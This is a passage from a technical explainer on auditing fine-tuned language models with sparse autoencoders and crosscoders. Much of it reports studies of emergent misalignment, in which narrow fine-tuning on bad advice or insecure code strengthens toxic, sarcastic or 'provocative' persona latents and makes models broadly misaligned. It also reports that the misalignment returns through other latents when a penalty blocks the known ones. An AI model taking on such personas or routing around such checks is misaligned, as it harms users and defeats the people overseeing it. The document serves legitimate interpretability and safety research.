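| Model | Latents chosen by description | Random latents from the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

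In Gemma 2 and Llama, the average rates for the random latents are low enough to rule out even one strong latent in either sample. Fifty rates that average 0.06% add up to 3%, so no single latent can have a rate much above 3%.

For a rough estimate, suppose that six of the top 200 latents cause the misbehaviour, about the number that Vetter and colleagues found per model, and that they are scattered randomly through the list. An auditor who steers with each latent in turn from the top would need about 29 tests on average to find the first one. Testing only the top 20 would give a 53% chance of missing all six. If reading the descriptions first narrowed the list to 31 latents without losing any of the six, finding the first would take about five tests on average.

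Reading descriptions therefore helps a great deal, but mostly when the reader knows what to look for. Vetter and colleagues looked for jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm because earlier studies had found them. Someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment might not have seen why sarcasm mattered. Some important latents also have harmless-sounding descriptions, such as "miscellaneous fiction" and "first-person narrative", which are both among the ten latents in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found them by steering with all 1,000 candidates, which they could do only because they had a grader for the behaviour.

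### Tracing a bad answer to its latents

OpenAI later developed a ranking that estimates how much each latent contributes to a bad answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, take a single misbehaving model and collect prompts that it answers sometimes badly and sometimes well. For each latent, they ask how much less likely the bad answer would have been if the latent's direction had been at its average level. Working this out exactly would mean running the model again for each of about two million latents, so they estimate it from the gradient:

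δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many other prompts, and d is the latent's decoder vector. The gradient g describes how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation, and a lower loss means a more likely answer. The first bracket measures whether more of the direction d would make the answer more or less likely, and the second measures how unusually active that direction is on this prompt.

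Suppose the latent's value is 3 on a prompt and 1 on average. If raising it by one unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2, then δ = 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. If the same increase raises the loss on the good answer by 0.1, δ for that answer is −0.2. The difference between the two is 0.6, and the latent's score is the average of this difference over tokens and many pairs of answers. A latent that affects neither answer scores zero, no matter how much fine-tuning raised it. The estimate is poor when the effect per unit changes between the average value and the actual one.

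Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model fine-tuned to give false health information, using 35 pairs of answers. They then steered with the top 100 latents from this ranking and the top 100 by activation shift. The new ranking's top 100 included more latents that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true of a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation shift to do even worse after broader training, which changes many behaviours at once.

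The same latent ranked first for both models and had the strongest effect in the steering tests. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" latent because steering with it makes answers aggressive and extreme. But GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments, so an auditor choosing latents by description could easily have overlooked it.

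Attribution doesn't require the starting model, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour. So it can help explain a problem that someone has already noticed, but it can't reveal an unknown one.

### Does fine-tuning amplify an existing persona?

Wang and colleagues propose that the personas exist before fine-tuning, that bad data strengthens them because stronger personas make the training answers more likely, and that the stronger personas cause the misbehaviour elsewhere.

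The second claim has direct support. When the team added #10 to the original GPT-4o, the model's loss fell on every training dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every training dataset of correct advice. Training adjusts a model to reduce this loss, so strengthening #10 is one way for training to fit the model to incorrect advice.

Steering is the main evidence for the third claim, and in *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu add a test that keeps the latents from rising during training. They used diffing and steering to identify a small set of misalignment latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice with a penalty that applied only when one of these latents moved beyond its original level in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of bad data, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The model still learned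 to give the bad advice it was trained on.

With longer training, the misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence that it did so through other latents or layers, bypassing the penalty. The latents they blocked are apparently the easiest route to misalignment but not the only one.

The first claim, that the personas come from pretraining, is harder to test with a fixed dictionary, because it can only show existing latents becoming more or less active. Latent #10 changes the behaviour of the original GPT-4o, which is more convincing evidence, because a direction created by fine-tuning would probably have little effect there.

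*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids the problem by extracting the persona without a dictionary and before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5 14B twice, once after a system message describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a message describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf did this in four domains and took the four main directions of difference in each. The sets from different domains had an overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

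Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations, and separately added the directions to the original model without fine-tuning it.

| Experiment | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model | up to 45.4% |

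This is the strongest evidence that emergent misalignment depends on something already in the model, but it has gaps. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any reckless speaker. That would prevent misalignment without explaining why training on narrow data normally causes broad misalignment. The random directions matched the persona directions in number, but not necessarily in how much of the activation they accounted for. Removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment, so other mechanisms may contribute once training is over.

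Nadaf also used a chat model, which leaves open whether the persona came from pretraining or from the later chat training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, offer some evidence that it came from pretraining. They took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to a second model that shared only the first model's pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. The effect is small, but hard to explain if the direction had no meaning before the two models diverged.

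### Where personas come from, and when they take over

Pretraining text may create these personas, but fine-tuning on more text of the same kind didn't produce coherent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the latents that induce misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical or mocking commentary. They fine-tuned models on these documents, both in their original form and reformatted as answers to questions. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time.

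GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these produced 10.4% misalignment with less than 10% incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0%, so both the villainous content and the question-and-answer format mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching the model a new one.

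Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers and vulnerable code written by people. Misalignment stayed below 1% in the models that remained coherent, and the activation of latent #10 hardly changed. Emergent misalignment may therefore be less likely when the bad data consists of ordinary human mistakes, although neither study rules it out.

A persona latent can also rise without coherent misalignment. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the unedited web documents, the targeted latent rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of them it rose enough to rank in the top 200. An alarm based on these latents would have flagged training that mostly made the models write like web pages.

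Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens the model's usual character. In GPT-4o, OpenAI found that the latent whose activation fell most normally fires strongly at the start of every assistant reply and on clear, practical explanations. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% incoherence. But subtracting such latents from the original model often caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the assistant latents protect against misalignment while the toxic and sarcastic ones drive it. The open models show a similar effect; in Llama, strengthening a latent linked to the assistant's role cut misalignment from 23% to under 2%. A developer who looks only for latents whose activation rises would miss the weakened assistant latents.

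### Rival explanations

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to represent characters. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on insecure code and fine-tuned control copies on secure code. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and answered a 30-item questionnaire on moral values ten times as each character.

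GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The answers also became less consistent. After insecure code, GPT-4o's ten ratings varied by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5 in 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question. This happened in only two after secure code and in none before fine-tuning. None of the four models became detectably worse at a standard knowledge test, so a general loss of ability doesn't seem to be the reason.

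The answers also differ from those of a toxic character. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave lower ratings for care and fairness. Without any role-play, most of the insecure-code models gave high ratings for all the moral values, including these two. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply swaps the assistant for a toxic character.

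Costa and Vicente looked for the same damage inside Qwen3-235B by recording its activations for 1,000 characters and measuring how many directions the differences between characters spanned. They squared the sum of the variances along each direction and divided the result by the sum of the squared variances. Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 because one direction dominates. Shifting every character's activations by the same amount doesn't change this number, so a uniform shift towards a dark persona can't explain a fall in it.

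At the last layer, it fell by 10.5% after insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. The studies of persona latents found the strongest effects in middle layers, where the characters barely collapsed. Average coherence scores also fell from 99 out of 100 to about 50 in both fine-tunes of Qwen3, so it is hard to tell how much the result would apply to a more coherent model.

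Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift towards a dark persona and lose its ability to keep characters apart. The evidence for the shift is currently stronger, because researchers have shown that adding persona directions causes misalignment and removing them reduces it. Nobody has yet shown that losing the ability to keep characters apart makes a model harmful.

Some of the change may have little to do with personas. Nadaf measured how the first step of fine-tuning would affect the probability of harmful answers. Insecure code raised it more than identical code presented as teaching material, as the persona explanation predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the increase that both had in common, and harmless chats raised the probability more than insecure code did. Nadaf doesn't know what causes this shared increase.

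*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains the spread of bad behaviour by similarity to the training data. According to Costa and Vicente's summary, the paper found that distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts harmful answers afterwards. Prompting a model to act evil produces a different pattern, which is evidence against a general switch to an evil persona.

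Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that could help distinguish a change of persona from collapse. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct and consistent, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

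## Crosscoders: one dictionary trained on two models

The persona latents all came from dictionaries trained on a single model. Such dictionaries have no latent for a concept that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder learns its dictionary from both models at once, so it can give a new concept its own latent. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in October 2024 to follow concepts through the layers of one model and to compare different models.

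### How a crosscoder works

Researchers run the same text through the starting model and the fine-tuned model and record a pair of activations for each token. The crosscoder computes one strength per latent from each pair, then uses those strengths to rebuild both activations, with a separate set of decoder vectors for each model. A sarcasm latent, for example, has one strength on each token but two decoder vectors, one for each model's way of representing sarcasm.

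Let h be the starting model's activation, and let a prime mark anything that belongs to the fine-tuned model. The encoder gives latent i the strength

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + eᵢ′ · h′ + cᵢ)

where eᵢ and eᵢ′ are the directions it looks for in the two models, and cᵢ is a constant that sets how easily the latent fires. The two decoders then produce

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

ĥ′ = b′ + z₁d₁′ + z₂d₂′ + … + zₙdₙ′

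where dᵢ and dᵢ′ are the latent's two decoder vectors, and b and b′ are constant vectors added on every token.

In the earlier three-number example, fine-tuning added a new component (0, 0, 1) to the activation (3, 5.2, 1.6), and the old dictionary misread it as more of a security hole and less Python. A crosscoder could instead learn a third latent, C:

| Latent | Strength | Decoder vector in starting model | Decoder vector in fine-tuned model |
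|---|---|---|---|
| A (Python code) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| B (security holes) | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| C (new concept) | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

Without the constants, the sums are (3, 5.2, 1.6) for the starting model and (3, 5.2, 2.6) for the fine-tuned one, and both are exact. Latent C has a strength of 1 on this token, but it adds nothing to the starting model's reconstruction.

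A crosscoder matches concepts across the two models by the text on which they fire, whereas a single SAE applied to both models matches them by direction. The two models can therefore represent the same concept in different directions in a crosscoder. Because the models share activation strengths, there is no activation shift to measure, and any difference between them has to appear in the decoder vectors. If the fine-tuned model represented security holes twice as strongly on every token, B's second decoder vector would be twice as long. If it did so on only some tokens, no single pair of decoder vectors would fit them all, and the crosscoder would need another latent to describe the difference.

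### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Training makes this quantity small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ × (sum over all latents of zᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖))

The first two terms are the squared errors for the two models, and the third is the L1 penalty. An ordinary SAE fixes every decoder vector's length at 1, but a crosscoder must let the lengths vary because the comparison depends on them. The penalty therefore multiplies each latent's strength by the total of its two decoder lengths, so halving the strength and doubling both vectors leaves the penalty unchanged. In the example, A contributes 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the sum, B contributes 4 and C contributes 1.

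A more obvious penalty would join the two decoder vectors into one and use its length, √(‖dᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ′‖²). The difference matters most for a latent that one model hardly uses. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the starting model. Lengthening the second vector to 0.1 would raise the joint length from 1 to about 1.005, so a tiny improvement in reconstruction would justify it. Adding the lengths separately gives 1.1, an increase about 20 times as large. If the improvement doesn't outweigh the larger penalty, training shrinks the second vector to zero and the latent becomes exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

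Consistent with this reasoning, Anthropic's *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that adding the lengths separately leads to exclusive latents, while using the joint length doesn't. The joint length does give a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active latents, so Lindsey and colleagues suggest it for work where finding model-specific latents is unimportant.

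### The relative decoder norm

To find exclusive latents, an auditor compares the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm is the fine-tuned model's share of the total:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢ′‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

| Latent | Length in starting model | Length in fine-tuned model | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned model only | 0 | 1 | 1 / (0 + 1) = 1 |
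| Starting model only | 1 | 0 | 0 / (1 + 0) = 0 |

Throughout, a score of 1 means that only the fine-tuned model has a decoder vector for the latent. Published definitions differ, so they need checking before scores are compared. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) puts the base model's length in the numerator, so 1 means base model only. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, also use 1 for fine-tuned only, but they divide the difference in lengths by the larger length and rescale the result to between 0 and 1. A latent with length 1 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model scores 0.75 by the formula above, 0.25 in *Delta-Crosscoder* and 0.83 by Minder and colleagues' formula.

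The cut-offs differ too. Minder and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to the chat model at 0.9 or above. Under their formula, the latent's base decoder vector is then at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require more than 0.95. If they used the simple share, the longer vector must be more than 19 times as long as the other. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

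The score also depends on how long each model's activations are overall. If every activation in the fine-tuned model were 1.5 times as long as in the starting model, an unchanged concept would score 0.6. The open-source code *crosscoder model diff replication* rescales each model's activations to the same average length before training to correct for this. Minder and colleagues saw the effect in Gemma 2 2B, where the chat model's longer activations moved the scores of shared latents slightly above 0.5.

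### Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model to see whether it would separate what the two models shared from what fine-tuning had added or removed.

The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, together about 1% of the dictionary. This fits the view that fine-tuning changes little inside a model. However, the gaps between the groups are weaker evidence than they look, because the penalty tends to push short decoder vectors to zero.

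Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several found only in the base model fire on human-assistant conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, including one that fires on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Fine-tuning might plausibly discard such a concept while teaching the model to be a different kind of assistant.

Lindsey and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked their examples and couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at the latents that fired on it. This approach helps an auditor who already has a suspicion, but not one who wants to learn what changed by reading through the list of exclusive latents.

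Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found a likely reason. They compared a smaller Sonnet-like base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, and found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive latents fired on texts with no obvious connection to each other. The researchers attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that giving a concept its own latent reduces the squared error by 3 in each model that has the concept, but adds a penalty of 1 per model. The net gain is 4 if both models have the concept and 2 if only one does. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent must fire more often to make up the difference, which it can do by covering several unrelated concepts.

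They tested this on artificial activations built from concepts they chose. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones. With 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often. Real language models are probably closer to the crowded case, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents. A rare new concept that an auditor is looking for might therefore share a latent with unrelated concepts or get no latent at all. Later designs try to reduce this competition for latents.

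### Shared latents that point in different directions

Fine-tuning can change how a concept is represented without making the concept exclusive to either model. Suppose a latent has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the starting model and (0.8, −0.6, 0) in the fine-tuned one. Both vectors have length 1, so the relative decoder norm is 0.5 and the latent counts as shared. But the vectors are at right angles (cosine similarity 0). The latent fires on the same text in both models, but each model represents the concept in a different direction.

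In Claude 3 Sonnet, the two decoder vectors of almost every shared latent were closely aligned, which suggests that they have the same meaning and function in both models. For a few thousand shared latents, though, the similarity was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they didn't investigate further. There were roughly as many of these latents as exclusive latents in either model, so an auditor who looked only at decoder lengths could miss a large part of what changed.

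The artificial activations support the idea that poorly aligned shared latents are old concepts in new directions. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues rotated shared concepts further between their two imaginary models, the crosscoder's shared latents became less aligned. In real models, the poorly aligned latents were more likely than the exclusive ones to fire in specific contexts, often on a single token, which should make them easier to name.

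A change in a concept's direction doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. Later layers read concepts from particular directions, so changing a concept's direction can alter what the model does with it. But if fine-tuning also adjusts those layers to read the new direction, the output may stay the same. An auditor would still need steering or a similar test to find out whether the change affects behaviour.

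### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers couldn't check the Sonnet result directly. Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and published the crosscoder and their results in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Their dictionary was much smaller, with 16,384 latents. They trained it on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations.

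On average, 81 latents fired on each token, and together they explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. That is good enough to study, but any change confined to the remaining 22% would not appear among the latents. The crosscoder may also have missed changes because Kissane and colleagues left Gemma's official chat format, which uses special tokens to mark whose turn it is, out of the training data. They did so because the format often made the base model malfunction, and they suspect that some latents specific to the chat model fire mainly on those tokens.

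The replication reproduced Anthropic's main results. The latents again formed three groups, and the vast majority of shared ones had closely aligned decoder vectors, with a few striking exceptions. However, about 225 latents were exclusive to the chat model and only about 60 to the base model, whereas the two counts in Sonnet were nearly equal. Kissane and colleagues didn't know whether Gemma or their own training setup caused the difference.

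Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied the question because they kept finding nearly equal counts of exclusive latents when comparing Anthropic's models. Crosscoders don't seem to force the counts to be equal, since on the artificial activations the counts followed the true proportions of exclusive concepts. The researchers also tested whether too many chat transcripts in the training text were producing chatbot latents for both models. Removing the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two counts stayed close.

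Another experiment gave a more promising explanation. This time both imaginary models had the same concepts, but some concepts fired at different times in the two models. The crosscoder represented those concepts as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. Fine-tuning could plausibly change when a refusal concept fires, for example by making it depend more on the user's request. If so, some of Sonnet's exclusive latents may come in pairs that represent one concept the two models use on different occasions.

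Two of the latents that Kissane and colleagues describe would fit this explanation. One, exclusive to the base model, seems to fire when the assistant starts to answer an instruction. The other, exclusive to the chat model, fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer starts. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to delete outdated representations of such conversations and replace them. But fine-tuning may only have slightly changed when an existing concept fires, and two hand-picked latents are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

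A comment on their post gives another reason to doubt that fine-tuning deleted a concept whose latent is exclusive to the base model. Fine-tuning might instead have made the concept active all the time. The crosscoder could then move it into the constant b′, which carries no penalty, and the latent would no longer need a decoder vector in the chat model.

### What a zero decoder vector would mean

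Crosscoders appealed to auditors because of the inference that a concept is new if its latent's decoder vector is zero in the starting model. In Sonnet, this would have narrowed a million latents to fewer than 5,000 candidates for what fine-tuning had added. Unlike Wang and colleagues' method, a crosscoder doesn't need prompts that bring out the misbehaviour or a grader that recognises it, but its training text must include something that activates the new concept's latent.

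An auditor must train a new crosscoder for every pair of models, but can reuse an existing SAE. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning uses more computing power relative to pretraining.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* explains that the training loss should give a concept found only in the fine-tuned model a zero decoder vector in the base model, because the base model never needs it for reconstruction. An auditor has to infer the reverse, that a zero vector means the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues question this inference because the L1 penalty can also remove a decoder vector for a concept that both models have. An auditor can test it by checking whether a supposedly new latent helps explain the base model's activations.

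## How the sparsity penalty produces false fine-tune-specific latents

*Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on sparsity artifacts, describes two ways, called complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, in which the L1 penalty makes a concept that both models have look as if fine-tuning had added it. In the paper's crosscoder, trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, about two-thirds or more of the latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model were not.

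### Complete shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly, as the earlier one-latent calculation for an ordinary SAE showed. In a crosscoder, this shrinkage happens separately in each model, so it can remove a concept's small contribution to one model while only shrinking its large contribution to the other.

Suppose that one latent represents a concept, and that no other latent overlaps with it. The concept's true contribution to the activation has length A in the starting model and A′ in the fine-tuned model. The crosscoder stores contributions of length a and a′, each equal to the latent's strength times its decoder length in that model. The penalty is λ times their sum, so the latent's share of the loss is

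(A − a)² + λa + (A′ − a′)² + λa′

The terms for the two models don't affect each other, and each pair has the same form as the loss for a single SAE latent. The best value for the starting model is therefore

a = A − λ/2

or 0 if that is negative. The same rule gives a′ from A′.

The table shows invented cases with λ = 1. The scores are relative decoder norms, first without shrinkage and then as the crosscoder would store them.

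| True contribution, starting model | True contribution, fine-tuned model | Stored contributions | Score without shrinkage | Score with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 and 4.5 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 and 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 1 | no latent |

In the second row, keeping the starting model's 0.4 would remove a squared error of only 0.16 but add 0.4 to the penalty, so training drops it. The concept then looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, which is a fairly mild mistake because the concept is more than twelve times as strong there. The third row is more misleading, because fine-tuning made an existing concept four times as strong and an auditor would conclude that it had created a new one.

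The last row shows that shrinkage can also hide a real change. Fine-tuning added a weak new concept, but in both models the penalty on its latent outweighs the reduction in reconstruction error, so the concept never enters the dictionary. The reverse of the third row would also be misleading, because a concept that fine-tuning had weakened from 2 to 0.5 would appear to have been deleted.

The penalty can also remove a concept from the starting model's decoder when the concept is strong on some tokens. A latent has only one decoder vector for the starting model, and it uses that vector on every token where it fires. If the latent always fires equally strongly, the best vector depends on the concept's average contribution over those tokens. Suppose the concept contributes 2 to the starting model on a fifth of them and nothing on the rest. The average is 0.4, and with λ = 1 the best decoder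 vector is again zero.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked out the one-latent case for ordinary SAEs. The same effect occurs in the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty, which selects a few variables and underestimates their weights. In SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, Wright and Sharkey found that reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations in five of the six layers.

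They also found that latents that fire more often needed more scaling up, even after allowing for average strength. The simple formula predicts that frequency should make no difference, because a rarer latent adds proportionally less to both the error and the penalty. This discrepancy matters for crosscoders, whose exclusive latents tend to be the frequent ones.

### Latent decoupling

Complete shrinkage leaves a concept out of the starting model's reconstruction. In latent decoupling, the reconstruction includes the concept, but through a different latent.

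Take a refusal concept that fires with strength 2 on the same tokens in both models, with a decoder vector of length 1 in each. The crosscoder can describe it with one shared latent or with two exclusive ones:

| Description | Penalty on each token, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|
| One shared latent | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
| One latent for each model | 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4 |

Both descriptions rebuild both activations equally well and have the same penalty, so the L1 loss does not favor the shared latent. If training produces the pair, one latent scores 0 and the other scores 1. An auditor would think that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another, although nothing had changed.

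Minder and colleagues also consider a concept that the two models use on overlapping but different sets of text. An accurate description needs three latents: one for the text on which both models use the concept, one for the text on which only the fine-tuned model does, and one for the text on which only the starting model does. Two exclusive latents can also represent all of these uses if each covers every use by its own model. Suppose the concept still has strength 2 and there are 20 relevant tokens.

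| Where the concept is active | Tokens | Penalty with three latents | Penalty with two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 10 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 10 × (2 + 2) = 40 |
| Fine-tuned model only | 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Starting model only | 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 60 |

The totals are equal again, but the false description uses one fewer latent. When latents are scarce, the spare one can represent something else, so training may favour the false description. The opposite holds when the models use the concept on identical text, because one shared latent then replaces two separate ones.

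On the ten tokens where both models use the concept, the truthful description needs one active latent and the false one needs two. An L1 penalty depends only on the total strength of the active latents, but a rule that limits their number, such as BatchTopK, can favour the truthful description.

### Latent scaling

After complete shrinkage, the concept is still in the starting model's activations, but no latent reconstructs it, so it remains in the reconstruction error. After latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept, so it appears in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling that checks both the error and the reconstruction for the concept.

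Latent scaling is based on Wright and Sharkey's method for repairing shrinkage. They gave each latent in a trained SAE a scale factor and trained these factors without the sparsity penalty, so that latents that fired too weakly could be scaled up. Latent scaling also fits a factor to each latent, but fits a separate one for each model to measure how much of the latent is present in that model.

For a suspect latent, let zₜ be its strength on token t and d′ its decoder vector in the fine-tuned model. Let yₜ be the vector in which the test looks for the latent. The factor β is the one that makes this sum of squared errors as small as possible:

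sum over tokens of ‖β zₜ d′ − yₜ‖²

Setting the slope with respect to β to zero gives

β = (sum of zₜ (d′ · yₜ)) / (‖d′‖² × sum of zₜ²)

The numerator measures how much of yₜ lies along the latent's direction when the latent fires. The denominator scales this so that β = 1 means yₜ contains, on average, as much of the direction as the latent adds. Tokens on which the latent doesn't fire have zₜ = 0, so they don't affect β.

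Suppose d′ has length 1 and the latent fires with strength 2 on five tokens. If the fine-tuned model's vectors extend 2 units along d′ on all five, then β = (5 × 2 × 2) / (5 × 2²) = 1. If the starting model's vectors extend 2 units along d′ on one of the five and 0 units on the other four, then β = (2 × 2) / 20 = 0.2. When a concept is either fully present or absent, β is its strength relative to the latent's, multiplied by the share of tokens on which it is present.

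The final score is the ratio between the models:

ν = β in the starting model / β in the fine-tuned model

A ratio near 0 means that the starting model has almost nothing of the latent on those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means that the two models have it equally. Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio twice:

- For the error ratio, yₜ is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high ratio points to complete shrinkage.
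- For the reconstruction ratio, yₜ is each model's whole reconstruction. A high ratio points to latent decoupling.

Here is how the ratios would come out for the invented examples, leaving shrinkage out of the decoupling case:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the starting model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage (true contributions 0.5 and 2) | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 | 0 / 1.5 = 0 |
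| Latent decoupling (strength 2 in both models) | 0 / 2 = 0 | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Real ratios are less tidy, because decoder vectors overlap and a latent's direction picks up parts of other concepts. Minder and colleagues therefore accept an apparently chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. A latent can pass even if the starting model has a little of its concept. For example, the concept with true contributions of 0.4 and 5 would pass, with an error ratio of 0.08.

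The test takes little enough compute to use in an audit. Fitting the factors took about six hours on one H100 chip per crosscoder, for dictionaries of 73,728 latents. As a check, the researchers measured how much each scaled latent improved the fit to each model's activations, and found that the ratio of the improvements closely tracked ν. This is only mildly reassuring, since the ratio and ν come from the same least-squares fit.

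### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained their L1 crosscoder on middle-layer activations from the base and chat models, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat text. The crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance, with around 100 latents active per token. They classified 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 as exclusive to the base model, based on relative decoder norm.

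Most of the 3,176 latents failed the latent-scaling test. Even with a much looser cut-off of 0.6, the researchers classed 2,132 of them (67%) as false. The official cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 are stricter, so at most 1,044 (33%) can have passed. With the same cut-off for both ratios, the crosscoder had 982 latents below 0.6, 201 below 0.4 and 13 below 0.2.

A stricter threshold on the relative decoder norm wouldn't solve the problem. Among the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios, Minder and colleagues found little relationship between error ratio and decoder-norm score. An auditor who kept only latents with a score very close to 1 would discard real differences along with false ones. The shrinkage formula would predict this, since it reduces weak contributions to zero whether or not the concept is exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

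The problem occurred in more than one pair of models. The table shows how many apparently exclusive latents were false at the 0.6 cut-off in each L1 crosscoder. In the medical and reasoning comparisons, the starting model was already a chat or reasoning model.

| Fine-tuning | Apparently exclusive to fine-tuned model | False |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) |
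| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) |
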